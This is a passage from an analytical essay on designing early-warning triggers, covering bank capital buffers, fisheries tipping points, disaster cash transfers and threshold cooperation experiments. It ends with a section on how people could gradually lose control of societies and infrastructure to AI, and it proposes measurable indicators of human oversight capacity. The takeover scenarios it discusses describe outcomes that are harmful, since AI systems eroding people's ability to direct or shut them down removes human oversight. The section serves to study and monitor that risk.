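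These counts also overstate how well the values would work on new cases, because the committee chose the values to fit the same crises. The committee reports that the gap was mostly below 2 in calm years and that a formal test found a good balance between misses and false alarms, but it gives no error rates. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), calls the conversion from gap to buffer "ad hoc".

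### Notice, release and judgement

Regulators review the buffer at least every quarter and announce an increase up to 12 months before it takes effect. Late data add to this delay. Döme and Sigmund (2025) note in their study of European buffer decisions, *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, that credit and GDP figures often arrive 6 to 12 months late.

In Britain, the guide reached its maximum a full year before the crisis, but these delays together would have lasted longer than that. A requirement in force in the third quarter of 2007 would have been announced a year earlier, using data from early 2006 if the figures were six months old. The gap in those data was 6.2 points, so banks would have entered the crisis with a buffer of about 1.3 percent, roughly half the maximum. With data a year old, the buffer would have been 0.75 percent.

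Reductions take effect at once, since a bank facing losses cannot wait a year for relief. The gap is little help in deciding when to make them. In Britain it was still growing in early 2009, when GDP was falling but the stock of credit was not. Measures from financial markets, such as the interest rates banks charge each other, respond much faster. The ESRB's experts found that several of these worked well, but most of the data came from a single crisis. The Basel Committee warns that some market measures had also risen sharply without a banking crisis following, so it leaves the release of the buffer to judgement.

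Building up the buffer also depends on judgement. National authorities must calculate and publish the guide and explain their decisions, but they may set the buffer higher or lower than the guide. The rules therefore fix the indicator and the trigger values in advance but let the authorities decide how to act.

### How often the gap is right

The ESRB's experts counted a signal as correct if it came between five years and one year before a crisis. They excluded the last three quarters before a crisis and the crisis itself, and counted signals at any other time as false alarms.

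They scored each quarter separately, so one long boom before a crisis could count as 17 hits. They also removed crises unrelated to domestic lending, and added episodes that could well have become crises if policy or an outside event had not intervened. Adding these is sensible, because a buffer that helped avert a crisis would otherwise look like a false alarm, but deciding what would have happened requires judgement. The results apply only to crises that grow out of domestic credit.

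The Basel gap, which uses total credit, was among the best indicators in that study, close behind the bank-credit gap. If a country has a crisis every 20 to 25 years, it spends roughly a fifth of its time in the four-year warning period. The bank-credit gap had a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 41 percent, so a signal raises the probability of being in that period from 20 to about 35 percent, and the absence of a signal lowers it to about 4 percent. Most signals are therefore false, but the absence of one is fairly reassuring about credit-driven crises, even if the true error rates are somewhat worse.

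Drehmann and Tsatsaronis tested how well six indicators predicted crises at different lead times. In 26 countries between 1980 and 2012, the credit gap was the best indicator from five years to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the share of income that borrowers spent on debt payments did better. In emerging economies, the gap was barely better than chance more than three years before a crisis, although that result comes from no more than ten crises.

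### Criticisms of the gap

**The trend changes after the fact.** Edge and Meisenzahl, in *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), found that later revisions to the United States credit gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revisions came from the trend, because the filter's estimate for the latest quarter changes as data for later quarters arrive. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that the revised gap predicts crises better only less than a year ahead, and that the gap calculated at the time does much better at the horizons that matter for the buffer. This is a good defense of the gap as a warning, but a weaker defense of the guide, which turns each point of the gap into a precise amount of capital.

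The choice of data can matter even more. For the Netherlands in late 2006, the formula gave either a strong warning or none, depending on the measure of credit. In the Basel Committee's table, which used lending by Dutch banks, the gap was at least 8 points from mid-2006 to mid-2007, enough for a buffer of 1.9 percent. With the later data that Döme and Sigmund used, the Dutch guide was zero throughout 2006. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis also report that the Dutch signal ended in 2004, four years before the crisis. They attribute this to the length of the boom, since credit that grows steadily for many years also raises the trend.

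**The gap stays negative for years after a boom** because the trend keeps rising for some time after lending has stopped growing. From 2015 to 2023, the median gap in the European countries that Döme and Sigmund studied was −16.75 points. Credit would have had to rise by almost 19 percent of GDP relative to its trend before the guide left zero. A low reading after a bust may be partly right, because borrowers have cut their debts. But it also partly reflects the previous boom, which is still in the trend, so a new boom could grow large before the gap signalled it. The Basel rules offer no protection against this except judgement.

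**The gap fits some countries badly.** Ireland's would have been positive continuously for more than 20 years, so it would have been little help with timing. Before the crisis of 2007–08, the gap averaged about −11 points in Germany and −6 in Japan, whose banks lost money on exposures abroad. Many countries in central and eastern Europe have data only from the mid-1990s, and the starting date affects the trend. So does any break in the series. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis calculate that a jump of 10 points in the credit ratio, like the one in Japan in 1998 when the compilation method changed, distorts the gap for more than 20 years. They recommend correcting for such breaks and using at least ten years of data.

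**The gap can rise in a recession.** The economists Repullo and Saurina object that the gap tends to rise when GDP growth falls, so a buffer tied to it would grow in bad times and make them worse. They prefer to use credit growth. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis found that the gap's correlation with GDP growth across 53 countries was only −0.08, and that it disappeared when they left out crises and periods when the guide was zero. They add that the buffer exists to protect banks from the credit cycle, not to steady the economy. They are probably right about building up the buffer. The objection is stronger for releasing it, as the British figures for 2009 show, but the Basel Committee already advises against relying on the gap for that decision.

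### The buffer in the pandemic

In the European Union, the countercyclical capital buffer became law in 2014 and had its first big test in 2020. *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint report by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, gives the results. At the end of 2019, the buffer averaged only 0.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in the EU, out of total buffer requirements of 4.0 percent. When the pandemic began, euro area regulators freed up 140 billion euros of bank capital, of which the countercyclical buffer supplied 12 billion, or less than 9 percent.

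German authorities announced a buffer rate of 0.25 percent in the second quarter of 2019 and withdrew it in March 2020, before banks had to meet it.

The trigger was built to detect crises caused by lending booms, but the pandemic crisis was caused by a virus, and other measures of credit had also shown no excess in the preceding years. The ESRB's test excludes crises of this sort, so the lack of a signal from the gap did not count as a missed transition. Banks still needed capital they could draw on whatever the cause of the crisis, and the trigger had been designed to provide it only for crises caused by lending booms.

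Following the guide more closely would probably not have helped. Across the countries in Döme and Sigmund's data, the buffer rate it implied averaged 0.16 percent from 2015 to 2023, lower than the 0.30 percent average that authorities set.

### A buffer held before the alarm

Many authorities have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which banks hold even when risk is neither high nor low. The United Kingdom was first. By January 2025, 17 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had followed, most with a target between 0.5 and 2 percent. Italy chose a different instrument, the systemic risk buffer, for the same purpose.

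The ECB/ESRB report lists several reasons for the change. Regulators may recognize a boom too late, so starting early gives them more time. Banks can raise capital gradually, which is cheaper. Regulators also have a buffer to release after shocks that no credit indicator could predict. Banks are often reluctant to use other buffers because they fear how supervisors and investors will react, whereas an official release makes it clear that they may use this one.

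Under the new approach, most authorities start building the buffer earlier and add more as the indicators worsen, but they do not expect this to raise the buffer at the peak of a boom. They would reduce the buffer gradually if a boom faded, but would lower it below the neutral rate only if banks were suffering losses or cutting back on lending.

The expected-cost rule supports this arrangement. With the error rates above, the probability of being in a warning period is still about 4 percent when the gap gives no signal. Holding a buffer at that probability is worthwhile if a miss costs more than 24 times as much as an unnecessary buffer. The ratio may not be that high for the full 2.5 percent buffer. But the first half percent of capital probably prevents more damage than the last, so the ratio should be higher for a small buffer. Shocks such as the pandemic raise it further. Drehmann and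 Tsatsaronis cite estimates that an extra percentage point of required capital lowers GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and that better-capitalized banks benefit the economy in the long run.

The drawback is that the buffer depends less on its indicator. Most of the countries surveyed want EU law to give the credit gap less prominence. As building the buffer becomes more routine, releasing it becomes the harder decision, and there is less evidence on when to release it than on when to build it.

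### Did regulators follow the guide?

Döme and Sigmund compared the guide with the buffer rates that authorities set in the EU, Norway and Iceland from 2015 to 2023. If authorities had followed the guide, a one-percentage-point increase in it would have been followed by a buffer about one point higher two quarters later. The estimated change in the buffer was −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.08. The guide was zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so the test relies on a limited number of cases, but it still rules out near-full compliance. Adding house prices, loan growth and other recommended indicators did not show that authorities relied on those instead.

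A policy of holding a positive neutral buffer was a much better predictor. Countries with such a policy set rates about one percentage point higher, as expected, since the policy consists of setting a higher rate. Rates were also about 0.4 points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. This could mean banks influence the supervisors they fund, but only seven countries were in this group and the result was statistically weak.

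According to the study, if the guide had applied before the global financial crisis, EU banks would have had an extra 287 billion euros of capital by the end of 2006. That would have covered all of the roughly 240 billion euros that governments later spent supporting financial institutions.

The country figures behind this total do not support it. Hungary accounts for 182 billion of the 287 billion, because the table gives its banks 11.3 trillion euros of loans to the private sector, about ten times as much as Italy's. That amount looks like it is in Hungarian forints, and the Danish, Swedish and Czech figures also seem to be in national currency. The euro-area countries add up to 55 billion. Converting the other four countries' figures at the exchange rates of the time brings the total to roughly 61 billion, about a quarter of the state support. The United Kingdom is missing from the table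 and would add to this total.

Even the corrected figure is on the high side. Döme and Sigmund describe their estimate as an upper bound, because it assumes banks had no spare capital and would have had to raise the full amount. It also leaves out the 12-month notice. The capital also would not all have been where the losses were. Spain and Italy account for about two-thirds of the corrected total, while Germany, with its negative gap, contributes nothing. The buffer would have helped, especially in countries with large domestic booms, but it would not have replaced most of the government support.

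### A weak indicator or an ignored one?

The buffer may have contributed little either because the credit gap is a weak indicator or because regulators ignored it even though it is sound.

The pandemic is a poor test of both the gap and regulators' response to it. The gap gave no warning that regulators could have ignored, and its failure to signal a virus is no evidence that it would miss a lending boom. The earlier crises are a better test of the indicator. Before 2008, the gap gave useful warning of most crises that grew out of domestic lending and did poorly when the losses came from abroad. But its many false alarms, the long negative readings after a boom and the contradictory Dutch results make it too weak to control the buffer alone.

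There is also good evidence that authorities did not follow the guide, but less evidence that this did harm. Gaps were far below zero in most countries, which gave authorities reason to distrust the guide, and on average they set higher buffers than it indicated. Europe has had no wave of credit-driven crises since the rules took effect, so nobody knows whether regulators would act on a strong warning during a popular boom. Because they are free to depart from the guide, they can correct its errors but can also put off an unpopular decision.

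A designer who thinks the indicator is weak should hold some protection at all times, use the indicator only to decide when to add more, and look for indicators that cover other causes of the same damage. If the problem is that officials ignore the warnings, better statistics will change little, and the designer should focus on what officials must do once the indicator passes its trigger value. A permanent minimum buffer is useful in both cases because it requires neither a correct forecast nor a new decision during the boom, although someone still has to release it in time.

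## Tying the alarm to action and keeping it credible

A good indicator is of little use if officials ignore the alarm, as bank regulators are free to do. An alarm can also do harm, because people may take more risk while it stays silent.

### How silence encourages risk

In 2025 Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, modeled a manager who decides how hard to press a system with an unknown tipping point. In a fishery, the model works like this:

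1. The manager starts with a belief about where the tipping point may lie and chooses a catch.
2. A scientific agency observes how the fish population behaves under that catch and calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point gets closer.
3. The agency sends a warning if the indicator is above the trigger value. The manager learns only whether there was a warning.
4. The manager updates the belief and chooses the next catch.

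The manager can learn about the tipping point only while the fishery is under stress, so learning is risky. With a warning system, the manager begins more cautiously. A warning then confirms that caution was right, while the absence of a warning suggests that the tipping point is further away, so the manager fishes harder. According to the University of Augsburg, where Diekert works, the total risk of tipping can be higher than without a warning system.

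An alarm can increase the risk of tipping by encouraging a manager to act when it stays off. Suppose that raising a fishery's catch gains 1 if the tipping point is far away and loses 19 if it is near. Raising the catch is then worthwhile only if the probability that the tipping point is near is below 5 percent. A manager who puts that probability at 10 percent will leave the catch alone and add no risk. Suppose the manager then gets an indicator whose readings average two standard deviations higher when the tipping point is near, with an alarm set to go off at 0.6 standard deviations above the average for a distant tipping point. If the alarm stays off, the probability that the tipping point is near falls to 1.2 percent, and the manager raises the catch. Across all possible readings, using the alarm increases the added risk of tipping from zero to 0.8 percent and the expected gain from zero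 to 0.50. The manager is right to accept the risk on these figures, but a system installed to make the fishery safer would have made it less safe.

A manager who starts at 4 percent would have raised the catch anyway, so here the same indicator reduces the risk:

| Trigger value | Risk of tipping | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No warning system | 4% | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 2% | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.7% | 0.69 |
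| 0.0 | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| −0.8 | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| −1.0 | 4% | 0.20 |

The trigger value with the largest gain is 1.1, and the safest is −0.8. Values above 1.1 are riskier and bring a smaller gain. At −1.0, the alarm sounds so often in safe conditions that it raises the probability only to 4.7 percent, so a sensible manager ignores it and the whole benefit disappears.

Diekert and colleagues reach a similar result in their fuller model. The trigger should be set between the level that adds the most economic value and the level that reduces risk the most, depending on the manager's priorities. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) found in a follow-up, *Early warning systems*, that the best design also depends on the size of the possible damage and the manager's attitude to risk.

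The model assumes that the manager's own actions determine whether the system tips. That fits a fishery under one authority better than an ice sheet, which responds slowly to the emissions of many countries. The model also assumes that the manager updates beliefs correctly, which real people may not do. The result therefore identifies a possible incentive problem but does not measure how managers behave. A designer aiming for safety can guard against this problem by limiting how much people may increase the stress after a quiet period.

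### What false alarms do to compliance

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after earlier ones have proved false. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, measured it with 240 students at two American universities. Each student played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half the students and 25 for the rest. All knew that losses would occur in half the rounds on average. Some got no other information, some saw the probability of a loss in each round, some got only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, and some got both.

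The table gives the share of decisions in which students paid for protection when it was the better choice:

| Information | Protection costs 75 | Protection costs 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 70% |
| Recommendation | 62% | 87% |
| Probability | 88% | 78% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

A plain recommendation worked best when protection was cheap and most students bought it by default. When protection was expensive, they needed a reason to depart from their usual choice, and giving the probability persuaded more of them than the recommendation did. A precautionary trigger usually calls for an expensive, unusual step, so the alarm should give both the estimated probability and the recommended action.

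Wrong forecasts reduced compliance most when students saw only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok counted both kinds of error, including losses that came after advice to take the risk. They estimated that each earlier error cut the odds that a student would follow advice to make the unusual choice by about 9 percent, or about 5 percent when students could see the probability. Ten errors would lower a compliance rate of 62 percent to about 39 percent with only a recommendation, and a rate of 88 percent to about 82 percent with the probability shown. Practice raised the odds by about 2.5 percent per round.

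Errors did not reduce compliance when the forecast favored what the students would have done anyway. People who lose faith in an alarm fall back on their default, so false alarms do little harm if the default is already protective. This is another argument for keeping some protection in place at all times, as bank regulators now do.

Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that in the United States, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's share of false tornado warnings was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), which studied coastal residents of South Carolina who faced two hurricane evacuation orders in the summer of 1996, found that the first storm missing them had little influence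 on whether they left for the second. People may forgive a false alarm more readily when they can see that the danger was real and came close.

None of this evidence comes from tipping points, where an alarm might sound once in a decade and it might take years to learn whether it was right. A designer should assume that false alarms reduce trust somewhat, and should publish in advance how many to expect. If an agency has announced that about three alarms in four will be false, the first false one will be less of a surprise.

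### Automatic action or a duty to review

An automatic trigger starts the action when the alarm goes off, whereas a duty to review requires officials to meet by a set date and publish a decision with their reasons. Automatic action is faster and harder to block for political convenience, but a broken sensor can set it off. Review catches such mistakes but gives people who dislike the action a chance to stop it.

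Suppose an indicator has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and the base rate is 5 percent. In 1,000 periods it gives 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Suppose also that a review panel blocks half of the false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the panel does net harm once it blocks more than about one of the correct alarms. If a miss is only five times as bad, the panel can block nine before it does net harm. Review is therefore best kept for expensive actions, which make a false alarm worse relative to a miss.

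A third arrangement, between these two, is to start the action on a fixed date unless a named official stops it. This leaves time to check the instruments, and the action still goes ahead if officials are absent or cannot agree.

### Humanitarian money released on a forecast

Ecologists have little experience with triggers of this kind. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes found no marine study that had tested preset trigger values tied to real decisions, and they describe the same gap in the other ecosystems they reviewed. Humanitarian agencies have gone further, because forecasts of floods and storms let them agree on funding and action in advance.

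In Bangladesh, the United Nations' Central Emergency Response Fund set up a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna River. Agencies would prepare when a ten-day forecast gave at least a 50 percent chance of a one-in-five-year flood. They would act when a five-day forecast put the river at least 85 centimeters above the government's danger level. Forecasts met the first threshold on July 4, 2020, and the fund released $5.2 million within hours. They met the second on July 11, and the World Food Programme then sent about $53 each to some 23,000 households.

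Pople, Hill and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and they still ate better three months later. The agencies did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. The study also covers only a flood that occurred, so it measures the benefit of a correct alarm but not how often the trigger would be wrong.

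If the forecast probabilities are accurate, forecasts that just meet a 50 percent trigger will be wrong half the time. Humanitarian workers call acting on a wrong forecast "acting in vain". By the expected-cost rule, a 50 percent trigger is right only if missing a flood is no worse than acting in vain. That trigger seems too strict when poor households benefit from the cash either way. The most likely justification is that the fund is limited, so money spent when no flood comes is unavailable for the next flood.

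The tolerable rate of false alarms also depends on the action. In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, Coughlan de Perez et al. (2016) designed triggers for the Uganda Red Cross based on how often its staff would accept taking each measure in vain and how long the measure stays useful. If a family can store water-purification tablets for a month, a flood three weeks after the forecast still counts as a hit, but an evacuation is wasted if the flood comes a few days late.

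### Cheap steps first

The Jamuna trigger is a graded response, in which weaker evidence leads to cheap or reversible steps and stronger evidence leads to costly ones. Dutch flood planners follow the same principle with their weak and strong signals.

Suppose a lake may be close to turning murky, which would do damage worth 100. A cheap package of measures costs 1 and prevents the change 20 percent of the time. Strict limits on farms cost another 20 and raise the success rate to 80 percent. The designer should compare the cost of each step with the extra damage it prevents:

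- The cheap package is worthwhile when the probability of a transition is above 1/(0.2 × 100), or 5 percent.
- The farm limits are worthwhile when it is above 20/(0.6 × 100), or 33 percent.

If all the measures had to start at once, the single trigger would be a probability of 21/(0.8 × 100), or 26 percent. The two-level rule does better on either side of that value. At a probability of 10 percent, the cheap package alone lowers the expected loss from 10 to 9. At 30 percent, the single trigger would start everything, for an expected loss of 27, while the cheap package alone gives 25.

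With a weak indicator, the upper level may almost never sound. Take the invented indicator from the start, whose readings average 1.5 standard deviations higher before a transition, and a base rate of 2 percent. A probability of 5 percent corresponds to a reading of 1.4, and a probability of 33 percent to a reading of 2.9. In 1,000 periods, the results from single readings would be:

| Level | Trigger value | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 980 |
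|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap package | 1.4 | 11 | 82 |
| Farm limits | 2.9 | 2 | 2 |

The cheap package should therefore include better monitoring, such as daily samples instead of monthly ones and a second, independent indicator. Otherwise the lake could pass the lower level and then collapse without passing the upper one. The package should also include steps that will speed up a later response, such as drafting the farm limits and agreeing on compensation.

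Different users may need different alarm levels. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "dashboard" with separate settings for people who face different costs and need different amounts of time to act. A water company might start testing for toxins at 2 percent, long before the government restricts farming.

### Reading, overriding and standing down

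An agency that neither pays for the action nor receives money from it should take the readings. It should publish them on fixed dates, with the estimated probability and the action the plan requires. A second laboratory should be able to repeat the calculation from the raw data.

The plan should name one person who can override the alarm and list the permitted grounds, such as a proven instrument fault or a known harmless cause. A weak economy should not be on the list. Any override should be public and in writing, and should lapse after a short period, perhaps two weeks for a lake, unless new data support it. Starting a cheap step early should need less authority than stopping an expensive one, because a mistake does less harm.

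#### Ending the alarm

If the alarm ends as soon as a reading falls below the trigger value, the action may start and stop repeatedly. Suppose the true level and the trigger value are both 1.5, and independent readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of 1. Half of all readings would then fall below the trigger value and end the alarm. If the plan instead requires three readings in a row below 0.5, any three consecutive readings have a 0.4 percent chance of ending the alarm. Once the true level has fallen back to zero, the alarm will end after about seven readings on average.

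Low readings may also occur only because the action is working. Before stopping, the agency should estimate how the system would fare without the protection, then withdraw it in stages and watch for a response. Du Plessis and colleagues add that intervention can distort the indicator. A measure may help a system recover faster from small disturbances but reduce the size of the shock it can survive. In that case, readings from before the action are a poor guide to safety during it, so the designer should test the indicator on simulations that include the action.

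The plan should also define a false alarm before one occurs. If the lake stays clear after farmers cut their fertilizer, some will call the alarm false and others will credit the cuts. The agency can estimate what would have happened without the cuts by using a model it chose in advance or comparable lakes where nobody acted. If neither is possible, it should record the result as unknown.

#### Protecting the readings

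Farmers who would have to cut fertilizer have a reason to keep the indicator low. With the invented indicator and a trigger value of 1.0, a single honestly reported sample detects 69 percent of approaching transitions. If an operator takes four independent samples and reports only the lowest, the hit rate falls to 23 percent, even though the operator hasn't falsified any measurement.

The agency should therefore choose the sampling times and places itself, keep every sample, and make unannounced checks. Changes to the formula should take effect only after a delay, and never during an alarm. Compensation also reduces the motive to cheat, but it may give others a reason to push the readings up. In Bangladesh, the agencies that would receive the money did not produce the river forecasts.

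### When several parties must act together

A single manager who believes an alarm can act on it, but countries sharing an ocean or an atmosphere would each prefer the others to pay for the response. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reported experiments in which fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made cooperation almost certain. This held when the damage from crossing the threshold was uncertain, but not when the threshold's location was uncertain.

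Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty people can face and still cooperate. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could give the group up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten more costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05, and everyone in the group lost €15 if its total was below a threshold. The students first announced nonbinding pledges, then contributed.

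Consider a student whose group is about to give enough to be completely safe. Holding back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the lost €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, holding back also raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. Giving the chip is worthwhile only if

15/W > 0.95,

so W has to be below 15.8. When the range is wider than this, each student does better by holding back, although the group as a whole would gain from full contributions.

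| Threshold, in chips | Groups out of 10 certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

As the theory predicts, results worsened sharply when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. With a range of 145 to 155, even the groups that were not certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed completely. An early warning that narrows the range from 100 chips to 20 would therefore be a large scientific advance, but it might not change the outcome.

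These students played once and knew the range from the start. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six contribute over ten rounds, with a surprise warning halfway through for some of them. At first, the groups that would get a warning knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. The researchers then counted how many groups would have reached a threshold of $120:

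| Information about the threshold | Groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | 70% |

With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance. The precise warning did clearly raise contributions in the second half, but only two of the ten groups that received it contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed safety, at a cost of $22 of each player's $40.

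A warning can also bring worse news than people expected. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 participants, in which some groups learned halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. These groups contributed much more than groups that got no warning and were still aiming for about 100, but no more than groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start. The researchers conclude that such a warning may come too late to prevent an overshoot. Uncertainty around the lower threshold did not significantly reduce contributions in this experiment, so its effect is less consistent than the earlier studies suggest.

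Fishers may also respond to a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, an experiment in Colombian fishing communities, found that the existence of a threshold was enough to reduce fishing effort. It recommends explaining what a collapse would do instead of waiting to locate the tipping point. That is good advice where monitoring is poor, but the reduction in fishing may not be enough to prevent a collapse.

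A trigger can help here because its value is known exactly even when the tipping point is not. Countries can agree that when a published indicator reaches 1.4, each will take a specified action. However, there is no natural penalty for ignoring 1.4, so the other countries have to impose one. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and enforces its rules with trade restrictions. Each party could also deposit money in advance and lose it if it fails to act.

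Interim targets may help too. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups that had to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game were modestly more likely to reach the final one. In a graded response, the cheap first step can serve as an interim target, letting each party see whether the others keep their promises before anyone pays for the expensive step.

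## A trigger for loss of human control over AI-run systems

Designers of triggers for lakes, fish stocks and banks can study past collapses, but no society has yet lost control of its affairs to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Pay for labor has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century.

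If AI can do most of this work better, institutions will need people less. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that does not. A government has less reason to please voters if it is funded by taxes on AI profits, and less reason to fear a revolt if its security forces are automated. These effects reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

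They call for research to find the tipping points beyond which human influence would be critically weakened, and for ways to measure that influence in the meantime. They suggest measures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

### Has anyone found a tipping point?

Nobody has shown that this process has a tipping point or observed one in a real institution. The case for one consists of arguments and simulations. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models institutions that hand decisions to AI and gradually lose the people who could make those decisions themselves. In the model, once human capacity falls below a critical level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will pay. The simulated institutions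 reached that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people had formal ways to contest AI decisions.

Accounts of how humans could gradually lose control explain the erosion in more detail than the final step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes damage that builds up until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The designer of a trigger would need to know what kind of event could do this and why people could not recover from it. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that automated security forces could remove revolution as a last resort, but they do not say how much automation that would take.

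Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a different gap in these accounts, which include only feedbacks that speed up the loss of influence. People who lose work or status tend to resist. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023. Jedlička therefore expects the process to branch, reverse or jump instead of moving smoothly toward disaster.

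This criticism matters for a trigger because a tipping point lies where the feedbacks driving a change overpower those resisting it, so locating that point requires understanding both. The criticism is less convincing as reassurance, because Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and resistance may become harder if employers and governments no longer depend on the people who resist.

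### What people would be losing

Definitions of loss of control differ in how late they apply. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the International AI Safety Report, which reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". That definition applies only after the point of no return, so it can't serve as an alarm. They also quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risks from people losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", an ability that operators can test while they still have it.

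*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to do rather than what an AI does, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People therefore need to notice what is happening, decide what to do and act, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Under this definition, control comes in degrees and at different levels, so a town can lose control of its water supply while the country keeps control of its army. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if a faulty system stops the water and nobody remembers how to open the valves by hand.

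This definition suits a trigger best because a designer can apply it to one system at a time. It also allows some calibration. Thousands of hospitals, utilities and banks use automation, and some will fail to take over when it breaks down. Designers can check which indicators gave warning of those failures, whereas a whole society may lose control only once. The results may not fully apply to a whole society, because it can't call on outside help as a hospital can.

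### Measuring whether people could take over

The simplest indicator is **the number of staff able to run the system without AI**. It falls early, because people leave or forget their skills long before a crisis in which they are needed. The count should include only people who pass a practical test, since a ten-year-old certificate is weak evidence of what someone can do today.

**The share of AI decisions that people review and reverse** is harder to interpret. If reviewers never reverse a correct decision, the reversal rate is

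reversal rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch.

Suppose the AI makes a mistake in 5 percent of decisions and reviewers catch 80 percent of those mistakes, so they reverse 4 percent of all decisions. A year later, they reverse only 2 percent. The operator can't tell from the reversal rate alone whether the AI now makes half as many mistakes or the reviewers catch half as many. The operator can find out by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the catch rate falls from 90 to 80 percent between quarters, the drop is nearly three times its standard error with 200 planted errors in each quarter, but only 1.4 times with 50.

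**The time needed to restore manual operation in a drill** measures how quickly people can notice a problem, decide what to do and act. Of the indicators here, it is also the closest to a direct measurement of recovery. Inferring the recovery rate from natural fluctuations would take far too long. If a control room takes a month to recover from ordinary disturbances, estimating the rate to within about 20 percent both before and after a change requires two records that together span more than eight years. The system must also stay much the same during each record, which is unlikely in a workplace that is adopting AI.

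In a drill, the operator creates the disturbance and times the recovery. An operator can hold four drills in a year, and if recovery times vary by 40 percent between drills, the average of four is accurate to within 20 percent. The drills also give staff practice, which slows the loss of skill that the drills measure.

A drill held on a quiet Sunday after a week's notice will overstate how well staff can take over. The operator should choose the date without telling the staff, include periods of heavy demand, and keep the AI off long enough for hidden dependencies to appear, such as a forecast that runs out after six hours. Early drills should use a simulator and then one district, because switching off the AI on a live power grid could cause a blackout. Even a successful drill shows only that staff can take over, not that managers would let them if manual operation cost the company millions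 a day.

### A hypothetical grid operator

Suppose an electricity grid operator needs 60 qualified staff to run its network without AI. It has 100 and loses them at a continuous rate of 8 percent a year. Retraining takes 18 months, and the count of qualified staff has a standard error of 5. By the lead-time rule, the trigger value has to cover the staff who will leave during retraining and the error in the count:

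trigger value = 60 × e^(0.08 × 1.5) + 1.645 × 5 = 67.6 + 8.2, or about 76.

As in the fisheries rule, the factor 1.645 leaves a 5 percent chance that the true number is already below 67.6, the point of no return, when the count reaches the trigger value. On average, the number of staff falls to 76 after ln(100/76)/0.08 years, or about 3.4, and to the floor of 60 after 6.4. The alarm therefore sounds just under three years before the floor is reached. Retraining takes about half that time, which leaves almost 18 months to check the count and make a decision.

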